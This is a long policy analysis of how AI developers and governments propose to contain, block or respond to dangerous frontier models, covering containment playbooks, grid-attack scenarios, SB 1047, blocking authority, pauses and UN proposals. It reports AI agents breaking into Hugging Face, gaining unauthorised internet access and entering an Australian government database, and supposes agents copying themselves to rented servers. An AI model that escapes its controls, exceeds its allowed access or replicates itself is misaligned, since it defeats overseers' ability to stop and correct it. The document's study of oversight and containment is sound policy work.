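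A playbook would matter most when the developer can no longer solve the problem by switching the model off. A developer can quickly stop a model running on its own machines. A central system at OpenAI can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. That doesn't help if a thief is running the model elsewhere, if the developer published the weights before anyone discovered what the model could do, or if an agent has copied itself to computers rented with stolen money.

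OpenAI hasn't published a sample plan, so this outline is an inference from how emergency plans work in other fields. The plan would start with a trigger, such as confirmed evidence that a model is running on machines its developer doesn't control. It would name the official who decides what to do, and a deputy. It would list people to call at any hour at cloud companies, at websites that host models, and in foreign governments. It would also rank possible measures by how much harm each could cause. Suspending one customer's servers is a small step, while cutting off part of a national network could hurt more people than the model would. Responders would also need to copy the affected disks before wiping them, so that investigators could learn how the model got there.

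The measures have to be coordinated because a model that copies itself can spread faster than a slow response can contain it. Suppose 100 copies are running, and each rents another server and starts one more copy every day. If responders shut down 40% of the copies at the end of each day, 100 become 200 and then 120, so the number still grows. To reduce it, they have to shut down more than half of the copies each day. One cloud company that can't be reached over a weekend could undo the others' work. Running the copies also takes money. If a suitable server costs $20 an hour, 120 of them cost $57,600 a day, so the plan should also include banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

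Once a model's weights are public, no playbook can recall them. Containment then becomes the kind of resilience Anthropic described, which means making the model less useful to attackers by fixing the flaws it exploits or warning the firms that sell synthetic DNA. OpenAI's paper acknowledges that a dangerous system might be impossible to recall, according to *Policy Analysis*, an online commentary. The commentary objects that the playbooks would involve the government but give it no authority to act without the companies' cooperation. This criticism is fair, because in an emergency one of the companies may be at fault or slow to act.

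Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* goes further and questions whether the playbooks are a sincere proposal, given OpenAI's lobbying against regulation. OpenAI raised the idea again in its June blueprint, which is weak evidence that the proposal is sincere. But OpenAI has enough experience running frontier models that it could have drafted a playbook itself and published it for officials to criticize.

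### An attack on a power grid

In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by working switches by hand, but the attackers had also wiped the software on some equipment, and replacing it took much longer. Those hackers were skilled people who had prepared for months. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the Hugging Face break-in as serious but limited, and as something that could have been much worse inside a power grid.

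In a hypothetical US case, a criminal gang downloads an AI model whose weights are public, removes its safeguards and runs it on servers rented from two cloud companies, one of them abroad. One January night, the gang's AI agents break into the control networks of a rural electric cooperative and two larger utilities. They cut power to 400,000 people and wipe the software on 300 protective relays, the devices that disconnect a power line when there is a fault.

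| Step | Anthropic's proposals | OpenAI's proposals | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Shared security centers and a unit that combines threat reports | AI tools for defenders and faster sharing of threat intelligence | A way to see what a privately run model is doing |
| Decision | None | A coordination hub | A named official in charge, and drills for a cyberattack |
| Containment | Isolated networks and faster removal of intruders | The hub, and playbooks for agencies to study | A working plan for a model on rented computers |
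| Recovery | A reserve of grid hardware | Recovery funding named as a problem | Repair crews |

The cooperative has no night security staff, so a shared regional center of the kind Anthropic proposed might be the first to notice the intruder. Anthropic also wanted a government unit to combine such observations with what developers see of their models being misused. But here no developer sees anything, because the gang is running the model itself. Investigators would have to trace the intrusion from the utilities' logs back to the rented servers.

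Somebody then has to decide what to do. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can already, by law, order utilities to take protective measures. Neither company's proposals include an equivalent authority for the AI side of the problem. An official might have to ask a cloud company to cut off a group of servers, knowing that some of them could also hold a hospital's records. OpenAI's hub would put the right companies in contact, but it isn't clear who would run it. When Hugging Face was attacked in July, it reported the incident to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

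People make such decisions better with practice. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular government drills in 2024. Anthropic asked for live drills, but only for biological events, and OpenAI did not ask for government drills in either its June blueprint or its Cyber Action Plan. The electricity industry holds a large exercise called GridEx every two years, and inviting the AI developers and cloud companies to the next one would cost little.

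To contain the incident, the utilities have to get the agents out of their networks, and someone has to stop the model itself. Anthropic's proposals are useful for the first job. They include data diodes, which let readings out of a control network but let no commands in, and guidance on using AI to remove intruders in minutes or hours. As for stopping the model, OpenAI could close the account if the model ran on its service. If it ran on the rented servers, the American cloud company would probably cooperate, but the foreign one might not reply. The duties in OpenAI's October blueprint cover companies that host and run AI models, but a company that rents out plain servers may not know that there is a model on them. A finished playbook would help most at this step, and no developer has offered one.

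Recovery depends on spare parts, and Anthropic's most practical idea is to use existing defense-production powers to stockpile relays and other grid and water equipment that takes a long time to manufacture. Suppose the utilities need 300 relays but have only 60 spares, a manufacturer needs 20 weeks to make the rest, and ten crews can each install and test three a day. With a full reserve, the crews would finish in 10 days instead of running out of relays after two and waiting the rest of the 20 weeks for more. But if only two crews know how to do the job, the work would take 50 days even with a full reserve, and Anthropic didn't ask for more crews. The reserve relays would also need new software before anyone installed them, or the gang could wipe them in the same way.

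### What the federal government has done about incident response

The US federal government's Action Plan of July 2025 had a short section on responding to AI incidents, which called for planning so that, if AI systems failed, the effects on critical services would be small and the response immediate. Under the plan, NIST, including CAISI, was to work with industry to bring AI into incident response teams' standards and equipment, including "fly-away kits", the packed hardware and software that a team takes to a victim's site. CISA's playbooks for cyber incidents were to cover AI systems and require agencies' security chiefs to consult their AI officers and CAISI. The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence were to encourage sharing information about AI vulnerabilities.

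The first task has produced the most visible results. In July 2026, CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reported that NIST was expanding its work on security baselines for AI systems. CSIS also wanted the government and companies to design a system for tracking breaches, so that defenders could recognize similar attacks and decide which repairs to make first. In August 2026, Mehta's *Out of Bounds* argued that the Hugging Face incident had exposed deep flaws in both the developers' security and the government's oversight.

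*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) summarizes ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The practices are the nearest thing in American policy to a containment playbook. But they address organizations that train or evaluate agents, so they are of little use to a utility that finds somebody else's agent in its control room. The revised CISA playbooks would be a natural place for advice for such utilities, but it is unclear how far CISA has got with revising them.

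The Action Plan also treats an AI incident mainly as a technical failure or a cyberattack. It gives no agency the job of finding and stopping a model running on computers its developer doesn't control.

### The "day after"

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately holding their own exercises to work through what might happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that shut off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months, or by October 2027.

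OpenAI confirmed that it runs "preparedness exercises" and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi reported that the planning included tests of worst-case scenarios but focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives believed regulation had no chance of passing at the time and wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. They expected Democrats to move fast to shut down AI, but to find that difficult because the economy depends heavily on building AI infrastructure.

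Preparing legislation in advance is sensible, since laws written in a panic are often bad and the companies know things that Congress doesn't. The account relies largely on unnamed insiders, who may not have mentioned some operational planning. Still, these executives expected an attack on power and water, and their companies' public proposals included no joint exercise with power and water utilities. If they thought an attack was a year away, they could have published the scenarios and asked the government to rehearse them. This would have helped utilities more than briefing senators did, and it wouldn't have required a new law.

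### Who should pay

Most of these proposals involve public money. An obvious objection is that taxpayers would buy the respirators and relays that make more capable models less dangerous, while AI companies earn the revenue from those models. A company that bears less of the cost of an accident also has less reason to prevent one. Anthropic suggested a common industry fund as one way to pay the evaluators who examine developers' models, but didn't suggest one for resilience.

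The companies reply that many attacks will involve models that American regulators cannot reach. OpenAI argued that AI with advanced hacking skills would "almost certainly" become available worldwide, and Anthropic pointed out that biological defenses also protect against natural outbreaks. A recent hacking campaign against South Korean financial organizations supports their argument. The security firm CrowdStrike, whose findings Curi cited, alleged that a hacker from China used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Claude Code, an Anthropic product, for help finding places to sell the data, which is the only step that even perfect American safety rules would have covered.

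This is a good argument for spending the money, but it doesn't settle who should pay. OpenAI itself says dangerous abilities spread because "techniques spread, competitors adapt" and open models improve. The leading developers therefore contribute to the risk from models they didn't make, which is a reason for them to pay part of the cost.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidized access to its cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships for essential services. The intended recipients include water systems, electricity providers and local governments, which have long lacked the money, staff and time for defense, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). This will help, and it will probably arrive sooner than anything from Congress. But none of the money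 will buy relays, and part of it is a discount on OpenAI's own products, which costs the company less than the same sum in cash and may leave utilities with a bill when the subsidy ends.

A levy would be a steadier source of funding. For much of the time since 1990, a small federal tax on each barrel of oil has financed a fund for cleaning up spills, including those nobody else pays for. Congress could charge AI developers similarly, perhaps only those above Anthropic's own threshold of $500 million in annual AI revenue. If those companies earned $100 billion between them, a 1% levy would raise $1 billion a year. Foreign developers who give their models away would contribute nothing, so taxpayers would still cover some of the cost. OpenAI had already suggested shifting taxes towards AI-driven gains to sustain public programs, although its concern was falling income from work, not grid hardware.

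## Did developers want governments to be able to stop a dangerous model?

Stockpiles and spare relays limit the damage after an attack has begun, but a government could also try to keep a dangerous model from reaching anyone. To do that against the developer's wishes, it needs blocking authority, a legal power to prevent, suspend or reverse a model's deployment. Anthropic asked for this authority in June 2026, less than two years after working to narrow a similar power in California. OpenAI wanted the government to test models and recommend changes but leave the final decision to the developer. The other large developers have said very little publicly about this.

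### The letters on SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have left the first decision about releasing a model to its developer, with no need to apply for permission. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer couldn't release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training started, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy it controlled. The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules and ask a court to step in before the model had hurt anyone.

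Anthropic objected mainly to this kind of action before any harm, known as pre-harm enforcement. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it did not support the bill as it stood. The state could have sought large penalties from a company whose safety plan it considered inadequate, when nobody knew what an adequate plan was. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own plan and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own plans, and courts to hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It also asked legislators to drop the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that the bill then provided for.

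It made three exceptions, allowing the state to act before any harm if a company failed to publish or carry out a plan, if it lied about the plan, or if there were "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". So Anthropic accepted even then that a state might have to intervene before anyone died, but it resisted letting officials decide in advance what counted as safe.

Legislators removed the division and narrowed pre-harm enforcement, although the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, was reluctant to abandon such enforcement completely, according to The Nation (2024). Anthropic (2024) cautiously favored the amended bill in an August letter, but still called the attorney general's power to seek early court orders a "vector for overreach". It predicted that more prescriptive rules could make sense in perhaps two to three years, once the industry had better-established practices, as aerospace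 does. Anthropic asked for blocking authority 22 months after the letter.

OpenAI objected to who would hold the power. In a letter, OpenAI (2024) argued that biological, nuclear and similar risks belonged with federal agencies, and it opposed giving enforcement to California's attorney general and a state Board of Frontier Models. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticize a single provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He slightly exaggerated, but the letter contains no argument against stopping a dangerous model. OpenAI could have written it because it was willing to accept a federal power to do so, or because it expected Congress never to create one.

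In a June 2024 letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta made the more fundamental complaint that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the safety tests it required. If that was true, a judge would have had little basis for deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta also argued the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models, because they might be held responsible for what other people did with them. The final bill partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk still applied to open models.

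Google claimed that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, which is too general to show whether it would have accepted a narrower power. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a legislative analysis that listed Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns", so neither was on record there as rejecting the bill outright. Microsoft also wrote to legislators, but its letter attracted less attention.

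In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom objected mainly to which models the bill covered, since smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. His veto left open whether a state should be able to stop a model. SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

### The proposals of June 2026

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes, but it could not "approve or block deployments". Instead, developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and would face "enforceable consequences" for failing to meet their safety obligations. Federal agencies could not use unevaluated frontier models, though as worded the rule would let them buy a model that had done badly in its evaluation. Courts could also make a company pay for severe harm. The Institute for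 Security and Technology argues that the other duties depend on this liability for their consequences, yet the blueprint covers it in a single principle.

OpenAI also wrote that no single lab should set the pace of AI progress. That is hard to reconcile with letting each lab decide whether to release its own models. Perhaps OpenAI meant that CAISI would keep Congress informed and Congress could slow the whole industry if necessary. This might work for a danger that grows over several years, but Congress can't do much about a model due out in three weeks.

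Anthropic would give a federal agency four grounds for action:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required safety documents or the outside evaluation.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator didn't get enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own risk assessment, or the evaluator, found that its models as deployed pose a significant risk of catastrophe, even with their safeguards working. The risk must involve biological weapons, hacking, loss of control or automated research that could make any of these worse.

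The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases, it could require a developer to restrict the use of models already deployed.

Anthropic also suggested ways to limit the agency. The agency might have to sue and let a judge impose the penalty. If a catastrophe was imminent, a provisional order could take effect before a court ruled, but lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency could act only on the listed grounds, not on its own opinion of how risky a model was. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions in a fast-track court review. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

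All of these are options for legislators to combine, and Anthropic accepted that they could start with a lighter version. Its public statements firmly support a power to "block or deter" dangerous models, but the company hasn't committed to how strong that power should be. An agency that can issue its own orders is a very different regulator from one that has to win a lawsuit first. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

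Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the change of position in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become very dangerous, but not how, so early legislation could easily have missed the worst risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary rules, where he thought requirements that hardly mattered could end up taking 95% of the compliance work. By 2026, the company's Mythos model had shown that the danger to cybersecurity was real, and he expected biological risks to follow.

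This is a good reason to act, but it only partly answers the company's 2024 objection that nobody knew which safety measures worked. The framework still calls frontier AI evaluation a "young" discipline. In effect, Amodei argues that the danger arrived before the tests were ready, and that waiting for better tests is now the greater risk. Someone who agrees with him about the danger could still doubt that today's tests are good enough to decide whether a company may sell its product.

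He wanted a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, and he wanted the release of unsafe models "blocked or reversed". The FAA must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, but Anthropic's framework has no equivalent certificate and is closer to a power to recall cars. A developer would publish its test results when it deployed a model. The outside evaluator would review the developer's latest general risk report, which is due only every six months. The text doesn't clearly require a developer to wait for either the evaluator or the agency before it releases a model.

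### One dangerous model under three sets of rules

Suppose the two biologists' company plans to release its model on 22 March. On 1 March, an outside evaluator concludes that the model poses a significant risk of helping someone make a deadly pathogen, even with its safeguards on. The chief executive thinks the evaluator is wrong and wants to keep the release date.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | Voluntary US arrangements |
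|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The company | An agency, a court or both, depending on the options Congress chooses | The company, unless officials find another law to use |
| How long does it take? | Up to a time limit set by Congress | Possibly days with a provisional order, otherwise as long as a lawsuit takes | No fixed time for a biological risk |
| Can the company release the model on 22 March? | Yes | Not if a provisional order is in force | Yes, unless officials intervene |

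Under OpenAI's scheme, if Congress gave a fully staffed CAISI 30 days for each evaluation and CAISI received the model on 20 February, it would have until 22 March to finish. If CAISI agreed with the evaluator on 15 March and recommended removing some of the model's abilities, the company could refuse, publish the findings with its reply, and release the model a week later. If CAISI were still working on 22 March, the company could release the model anyway.

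Publishing the findings might still change the chief executive's mind. Few hospitals or banks would want to buy a model that the government had just linked to biological weapons, and plaintiffs would cite the findings in any later lawsuit. These risks would strongly deter a company with cautious customers and plenty of money, but only weakly deter one that will go bankrupt without a successful product this spring.

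In Anthropic's scheme, the evaluator's conclusion gives the agency grounds to act. If Congress requires the agency to sue and doesn't allow provisional orders, the company can release the model while the case continues. With a provisional order, the agency could halt the release on 5 March for, say, 30 days, and a judge could hear both sides before the order expired. The company might then strengthen its filters, have the evaluator test the model again and release it in May.

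The lawyers would probably argue about the word "imminent". A terrorist could need many months to make a pathogen, so the company could say that no catastrophe was imminent even though the release was. This matters most if the company plans to publish the model's weights, because an order issued after people have downloaded them would be useless. Congress could avoid the problem by allowing provisional orders whenever an irreversible release is imminent.

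The case is harder when the evaluator is satisfied but government virologists, using classified questions, are not. If the agency can't act on its own assessment of risk, it can't use the virologists' result, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted the government involved in testing partly because it knows things companies don't. Anthropic would eventually let a government body take over the evaluator's job. That would solve this problem, but the government would then both make the finding and act on it, leaving the courts as the only independent check.

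Under the voluntary arrangements, CAISI could test the model and tell the company what it found, but the company could still release the model. The June 2026 executive order would help little because its threshold concerns hacking. If the release broke the company's published safety rules, California could seek a fine of up to $1 million under SB 53, a very small sum for a frontier developer.

Officials might still stop the model some other way, as they did when they used export controls on Anthropic's own models within days of its request for a blocking law. The government could therefore already stop some models, but it had no law setting out the grounds, a time limit and a quick route to a judge, the protections Anthropic had just proposed.

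### A model that never leaves the company

If a chief executive cancels a model's release and lets several hundred engineers use it for their own research, the public can't misuse it. But a spy could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could get around its controls, as OpenAI's internal research model did in the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI's plan makes evaluation compulsory "before public release", so CAISI wouldn't have to evaluate a model that a company used only internally. Outside assessors would send CAISI their findings on internal models, and CAISI could warn other agencies and policymakers, but nobody could order the company to stop using the model.

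Anthropic's text probably covers models used only inside the company, though this has to be inferred from several provisions. A developer's risk reports would have to include any model it "deploys internally" that is substantially riskier than those it sells, and evaluators would get access to its most capable models. If internal use counts as deployment, a finding of significant risk would be grounds for action, and the agency could seek limits on the model's "usage" as well as on access to it. Automated research is one of the four risks, and much of it happens inside companies, which supports this reading. But Amodei's essay discusses blocking only in terms of release and deployment, and a company could argue that the power is limited to those.

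The company could also start using the model the day after it publishes a risk report and not have to mention that use for six months. A model still in training might not count as deployed, so the agency might have no power over the training run.

The voluntary arrangements have the largest gap. The executive order covers early access to a model before its developer gives it to trusted partners, but this company will never give its model to any. CAISI could examine the model if the company offered it, but could do nothing otherwise.

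The vetoed California bill was clearer than any of them. It would have banned a developer from using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or complying with the law. The engineers' research would have been illegal as soon as it went beyond testing. But the ban wouldn't necessarily have covered the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI was testing its models at the time. The bill would also have required developers to have a working way to shut a model down before they began training it, which was more relevant to accidents during testing.

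### OpenAI's pauses and the White House Accord

By September, OpenAI was talking about stopping development as well as testing releases. Lehane called on governments to agree on "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". He wrote that if a company couldn't meet certain bars without slowing down, safety should come first.

This goes further than the June blueprint, because it covers development inside the company. But Lehane didn't say who should decide that a developer had missed a safety bar, or what should happen to one that carried on. He still recommended the blueprint, under which CAISI can't block anything. He also wrote that OpenAI expected to support serious bills even when they weren't exactly what it would have designed, so it might accept a blocking power that somebody else proposed, though there is no sign yet that it would ask for one.

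OpenAI was already stopping some of its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns by trial and error. On 20 September, eleven days after Lehane's statement, it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. That pause lasted until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment.

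The central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds somewhat resembles the shutdown capability in the bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024. The system is fast enough for most purposes, although a thousand agents that each ran a command every five seconds could still run 7,000 commands before they stopped. It will usually take longer for somebody to notice a problem and give the order than for the system to halt the output.

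OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, and it reviews a model before staff can use it and again before the public can. In effect, the company can block its own models, even from internal use. The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop frontier training for more than a week and then resume, which weakens the claim that orders to pause training would be unworkable. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if a company didn't want to stop, because OpenAI chose to pause and no law would have prevented it from resuming a day later.

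The White House Accord of 29 September leaves the decision in the same place. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. Reuters reported that the White House announced on 3 December that all six had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

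An auditor can find out whether a company follows its own rules, and a safety team can object to a release. Both are useful, particularly for internal models, which the public never sees. But the commitments are voluntary, so if an auditor reports that a company ignored its safety team, the company can keep selling the model, and the government would have to find another law to intervene.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI

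None of these five appears to have published a detailed position in 2026 on government authority to block dangerous models. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists two of them, Google DeepMind and xAI, among the companies Anthropic's proposal would cover, with Meta as a possibility.

Google and Meta have accepted voluntary testing and, in the Accord, voluntary audits. Neither is close to agreeing to let an official stop a release, and their 2024 letters suggest they would at least want much clearer standards first. Microsoft agreed to let CAISI test its models but isn't one of the Accord's six signatories. Nvidia mainly sells chips to the other companies, and its signature on the Accord is little evidence of what it thinks about letting governments stop a model.

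xAI is the least predictable. Its owner, Elon Musk, wrote in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, which put him closer to supporting pre-harm enforcement than Google, Meta or OpenAI. That was a personal statement on a bill that died a month later, and xAI has not followed it with a proposal of its own.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Google, Microsoft and xAI all signed at least part of the Act's code of practice, so they can evidently do business under a law that contains this power, though they may not support it.

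### The case for and against a power to stop

The best argument for letting governments block a release is that a company can't pay for the worst harm it might cause. Suppose a company worth $100 billion expects to make $3 billion by releasing a model now, and the release carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it still expects to come out $2 billion ahead. Publishing an evaluator's findings would deter the release only if customers left as a result, and the threat of a lawsuit would hardly deter it, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage.

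Anthropic made a version of this argument in 2024, when it wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It proposed to fix the incentives mainly with more liability. Its 2026 proposal fits the problem better, because liability works for moderate disasters but fails for the largest ones.

The strongest argument against letting governments block models is that the tests for danger are poor. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and evaluators catch 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly flag 20% of safe ones. They would flag an average of about 4.7 models a year, and roughly four in five of those would be safe. These numbers are invented, but real ones could easily be worse, since the Institute for Security and Technology found that experts hadn't agreed on how to measure any of the main risks. Meta's complaint about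 missing benchmarks was self-interested, but it was still partly valid two years later.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly delaying a model by a month costs its developer money and may deprive defenders of a tool they need, such as one that finds flaws in hospital software before criminals do. Releasing a model that helps somebody start an epidemic could kill a great many people. Because the second mistake could do so much more harm, it can be right to block a model that is probably safe, provided the block is short and leads quickly to a better test. The same evidence wouldn't justify keeping the model off the market for a year.

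An administration could also abuse the law by blocking a model to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic had reason to think about this, because it was fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk when it published the framework, as The Next Web noted. But the possibility of abuse is more a reason to write the law carefully than to have none. An administration can already punish a company through export controls or procurement rules, as Anthropic discovered. A blocking law with listed grounds, equal treatment and quick judicial review would give that company a better defense than it has now, as long as Congress also limited the use of other powers for the same purpose.

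On balance, the case for a narrow power is stronger, at least for biological risks and for models whose weights a developer is about to publish. An agency could suspend a release for 30 days, based on its own tests or an outside evaluator's, if it gave a judge its reasons and published as much of them as it safely could. After that, only a court could extend the suspension. The same rule could apply to risky models used inside a company. For loss of control, where the tests are least mature, governments might do better to start by requiring a working shutdown system and proof that the developer has tried it.

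Even a well-designed power to block models would apply only to developers that American courts can reach, so it would not stop a foreign company from publishing a similar model. Blocking an American model may therefore give the government only the months until somebody else releases an equivalent. The block's value depends on whether the government uses that time to fix vulnerable software, screen DNA orders and stock up on treatments.

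## What did developers ask of other governments and of international bodies?

A dangerous model can harm people in countries whose governments have no authority over its developer. Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Australian officials would have wanted to know what else the agent had accessed, and the best evidence was probably in the logs of OpenAI, an American company.

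In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asked democracies to develop "trusted channels for information sharing, and coordinated responses to serious incidents". It suggested that the network of national AI safety institutes could build the technical understanding for this and later help governments check whether agreed safeguards were in place. But it didn't specify who would share information through these channels, which incidents were serious enough to report, or what a coordinated response would involve.

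OpenAI filled in some of this on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It wanted the institutes to help set standards through CAISI, and countries to share a way of classifying, tracking and responding to incidents (Curi 2026, *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*). An OpenAI official told Axios that the standards should cover incidents in test settings as well as in the real world. This improved on the blueprint's reporting rule for American developers, which mentioned only deployed models.

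If incident alerts also went through CAISI, the network would be simpler. Ten countries need 45 separate lines to connect every pair, but only nine if they all connect through one of them. But Australia would then learn about an American company's agent from a small American agency, which might be slow or under political pressure to wait. It would be better for the developer to warn the affected government directly and copy in CAISI.

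OpenAI's June request also left out China, which has most of the other leading developers. The weekend before OpenAI's September proposal, the US Treasury secretary and China's vice premier had already discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow US–China deal on incidents among that week's results.

### An agreed slowdown

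Lehane wanted countries to have compatible versions of the safety bars he proposed on 9 September for slowing or stopping development. But he thought the United States had to establish credible standards at home before it could lead abroad.

The case for an international agreement is that a developer that pauses alone can lose its lead to a less cautious rival. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival. If it pauses alone for three months, its lead shrinks to one month. If it pauses alone for six, it falls two months behind. If both pause for six months, the lead is still four months and both have had time to work on safety. OpenAI paused alone later that month, but for only eleven days.

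Countries that agree to a pause need a way to tell whether the others have stopped. Inspectors could monitor a large data center's electricity use, but the same chips train models and run them for customers, so high use doesn't prove that anyone is cheating. Inspectors would probably need to look at what the chips are doing, and no government would readily allow a rival's inspectors to do that. OpenAI's June blueprint mentions "confidence-building measures" for checking safeguards, but none of its proposals explains how one country would verify another's pause.

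OpenAI later became more specific about when to pause. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a post in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the company called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new threshold, and the first check would test how well people can monitor the model.

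One proposed measure of progress is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to dispute, but companies would need to use the same text, keep it out of their training data and correct for the different ways their models divide it up. A low score also doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests and left the threshold open.

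### The speech to the Security Council

Companies had addressed the UN Security Council before 23 September 2026, when France convened the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the world couldn't rely on big technology companies to guarantee safety, and asked for work on ways to test models for dangerous capabilities and misuse (Lederer, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*, 2023). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, briefed the Council in December 2024 (UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2024).

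Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made four requests. The fullest account is IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), from a Chinese technology site:

- National and international standards for frontier AI that complement each other. They should measure capabilities, assess risks, establish whether safeguards are good enough and keep meaningful human oversight as systems become more autonomous.
- Common measures that let countries compare evidence and verify compliance.
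- Accurate, fast procedures for reporting and classifying incidents, so that the world can learn from failures before one becomes a disaster.
- Secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts can share new vulnerabilities and threats.

Altman added that the standards shouldn't lock in existing companies or favor closed models over open ones, and that each government could decide how to write them into its law. He asked governments to agree on standards but doesn't seem to have proposed a treaty, a new UN body or a reporting deadline. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) therefore overstated his request when it reported that the heads of AI companies had pleaded with the UN to set controls on the technology.

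Altman doesn't seem to have asked for an agreed slowdown either, although Lehane had called for one two weeks earlier. Instead, he said that companies shouldn't train a model without a strong case that people can control it, and that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He was speaking three days into OpenAI's own pause. But both OpenAI and Anthropic had also released new models within the previous week (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*).

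Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems so that states could check each other's commitments, common standards for testing models, and notification of incidents significant to global security. Starting with biological weapons is sensible because most countries have already renounced them by treaty. But that treaty has no inspection system, which makes verification the harder part of his proposal.

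Hugging Face was the victim of the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested making developers share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. With a trace, a victim could find out which files an agent had opened without relying on the developer's summary. Developers would need to remove passwords and details of unfixed vulnerabilities first, and they could use that as an excuse to remove too much.

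### How governments replied

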